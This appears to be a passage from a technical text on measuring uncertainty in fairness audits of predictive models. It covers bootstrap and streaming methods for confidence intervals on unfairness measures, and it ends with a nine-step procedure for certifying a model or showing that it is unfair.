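Full retraining often takes too much computation. Roy and Mohapatra (2023), in *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid it for linear classifiers trained on a stream of data by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each person. They prove that the parameters of such a model are approximately normal in large samples, even when training includes a fairness constraint. Their algorithm trains many copies of the model in parallel and multiplies each copy's adjustments by random weights. It then computes each copy's unfairness on a held-out dataset and uses the spread to form a confidence interval. The theory does not cover deep neural networks.

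Panero and colleagues use a nested bootstrap, which works for any model that an analyst can retrain:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data and split it into a training part and a validation part.
2. Draw a further bootstrap sample from the training part and fit a model to it with the required level of fairness.
3. Measure the model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then repeat the whole procedure.

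They applied it to the grades of 20,800 law students and to reoffending among 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data. Their measure of unfairness, a weaker criterion than demographic parity, is roughly the share of the model's explanatory power that comes from race, sex and age. In both datasets the unfairness of the fitted models was centred close to the target, with part of the distribution above it. A designer who sets the target at the legal limit should expect some of the resulting models to exceed it.

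For the law students, the intervals for the coefficients were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring targets, but for COMPAS, models with targets of 0.2 and 0.5 had overlapping intervals even though their point estimates were far apart. Panero and colleagues also warn against tightening the constraint until the coefficients of the protected attributes are no longer significant, because the intervals may shrink as fast as the coefficients.

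The first step resamples the data before splitting it, which is a weakness because copies of the same person can land in both the training and validation parts. With 70% of the data used for training, about 36% of the people in the validation part would also have been used to fit the model. This overlap matters little for a regression with a dozen inputs, but it would make a flexible model look fairer than it is. Splitting the data first avoids the problem.

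An outside auditor usually cannot retrain the model, so they can only compute an interval for the fixed model. Even that requires data from people whom the developer did not use to train the model or adjust its scores, because a gap that vanishes on the calibration data can persist among new people, as it did in the Californian income study by Wang and colleagues.

### Queries and data streams

When an audit runs continuously, with scores arriving from several branches or servers, storing every score may be impractical. Basu and Chanda (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Wasserstein and TV Distances*, keep only a summary. Their algorithm divides the score range into narrow buckets and counts the scores in each, using a limited number of counters. When the counters run out, it subtracts the median count from all of them, which frees the counters of the rarest buckets. An auditor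 can merge summaries from different sources.

If each group's scores have a density bounded above and away from zero, a stream of order log(1/δ)/ε² scores per group is enough for the estimated W_1 to be within 4ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The memory needed grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are not specified, so an auditor cannot compute a numerical interval from this result. The density assumption also rules out ties and gaps in the scores.

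Basu and Chanda tested the algorithm on 416,625 census records, split about evenly between men and women and arriving from ten sources. A linear regression predicted income, and a logistic regression predicted whether income exceeded $40,000. The error in the estimated distance between men's and women's outputs fell below 10% with 12,500 buckets for the linear regression and 750 for the logistic regression. This error is relative to the distance computed from all the bucketed scores, so it includes the error from summarizing those scores but not sampling error.

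A simpler method works for scores between 0 and 1. An auditor can keep 1,000 counters per group, one for each bucket of width 0.001, and treat every score as the midpoint of its bucket. This moves each score by at most 0.0005, so by the triangle inequality W_p changes by at most 0.001 for any p. Widening the interval by 0.001 at each end therefore preserves its coverage. The more elaborate algorithm is worthwhile for unbounded outputs such as predicted incomes.

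If an auditor computes a new 95% interval every month as data arrive, the chance that at least one of them misses the true value grows with time. One remedy is to allow the interval at look t an error probability of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), because these probabilities add up to at most 0.05 over any number of looks. At the hundredth look, the DKW bound is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be for a single look, but the growing sample usually more than offsets this.

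### A procedure for an audit

The steps below assume scores between 0 and 1 and an auditor who wants either to certify a model or to show that it is unfair.

1. Before seeing any results, fix the groups, the scale of the score, the tolerance and the value of p. Choose W_1 unless large gaps for a few people matter more than the average gap. Its interval needs fewer conditions, and ties affect it less.
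2. Decide whether the question is about one model or about a training procedure. For one model, collect people whom the developer used for neither training nor calibration. For a procedure, retrain the model repeatedly and report the spread of the distances, including the worst.
3. Plot the scores. If they take only a few values, or cluster around a few values, use the cut-off-by-cut-off interval. If the steps are tiny compared with the sampling noise, treat the scores as continuous.
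4. For each pair of groups, compute the noise, s√(1/n + 1/m), where s is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If the tolerance is less than about five times the noise, do not use the normal interval to certify. This check does not look at the estimated distance, so the data cannot steer the choice of method towards a pass.
5. Compute the upper limit for each pair. Use the distribution-free interval whenever it is short enough to be useful, and the normal interval for W_1 if step 4 allows it. Do not use the ordinary bootstrap for this limit in small samples or near parity, because it can end too low.
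6. Certify the model only if every pair's upper limit is below the tolerance. No correction for the number of pairs is necessary.
7. To show that the model violates exact parity, use a permutation test. To show that it exceeds the tolerance, use the lower limits. In both cases, correct for the number of pairs.
8. If neither conclusion holds for a pair, record it as undecided and state how many more people the audit would need. Treating it as a pass would reward developers for collecting little data on small groups.
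9. Publish the group sizes, the method and the intervals, together with the curve of approval gaps by cut-off.
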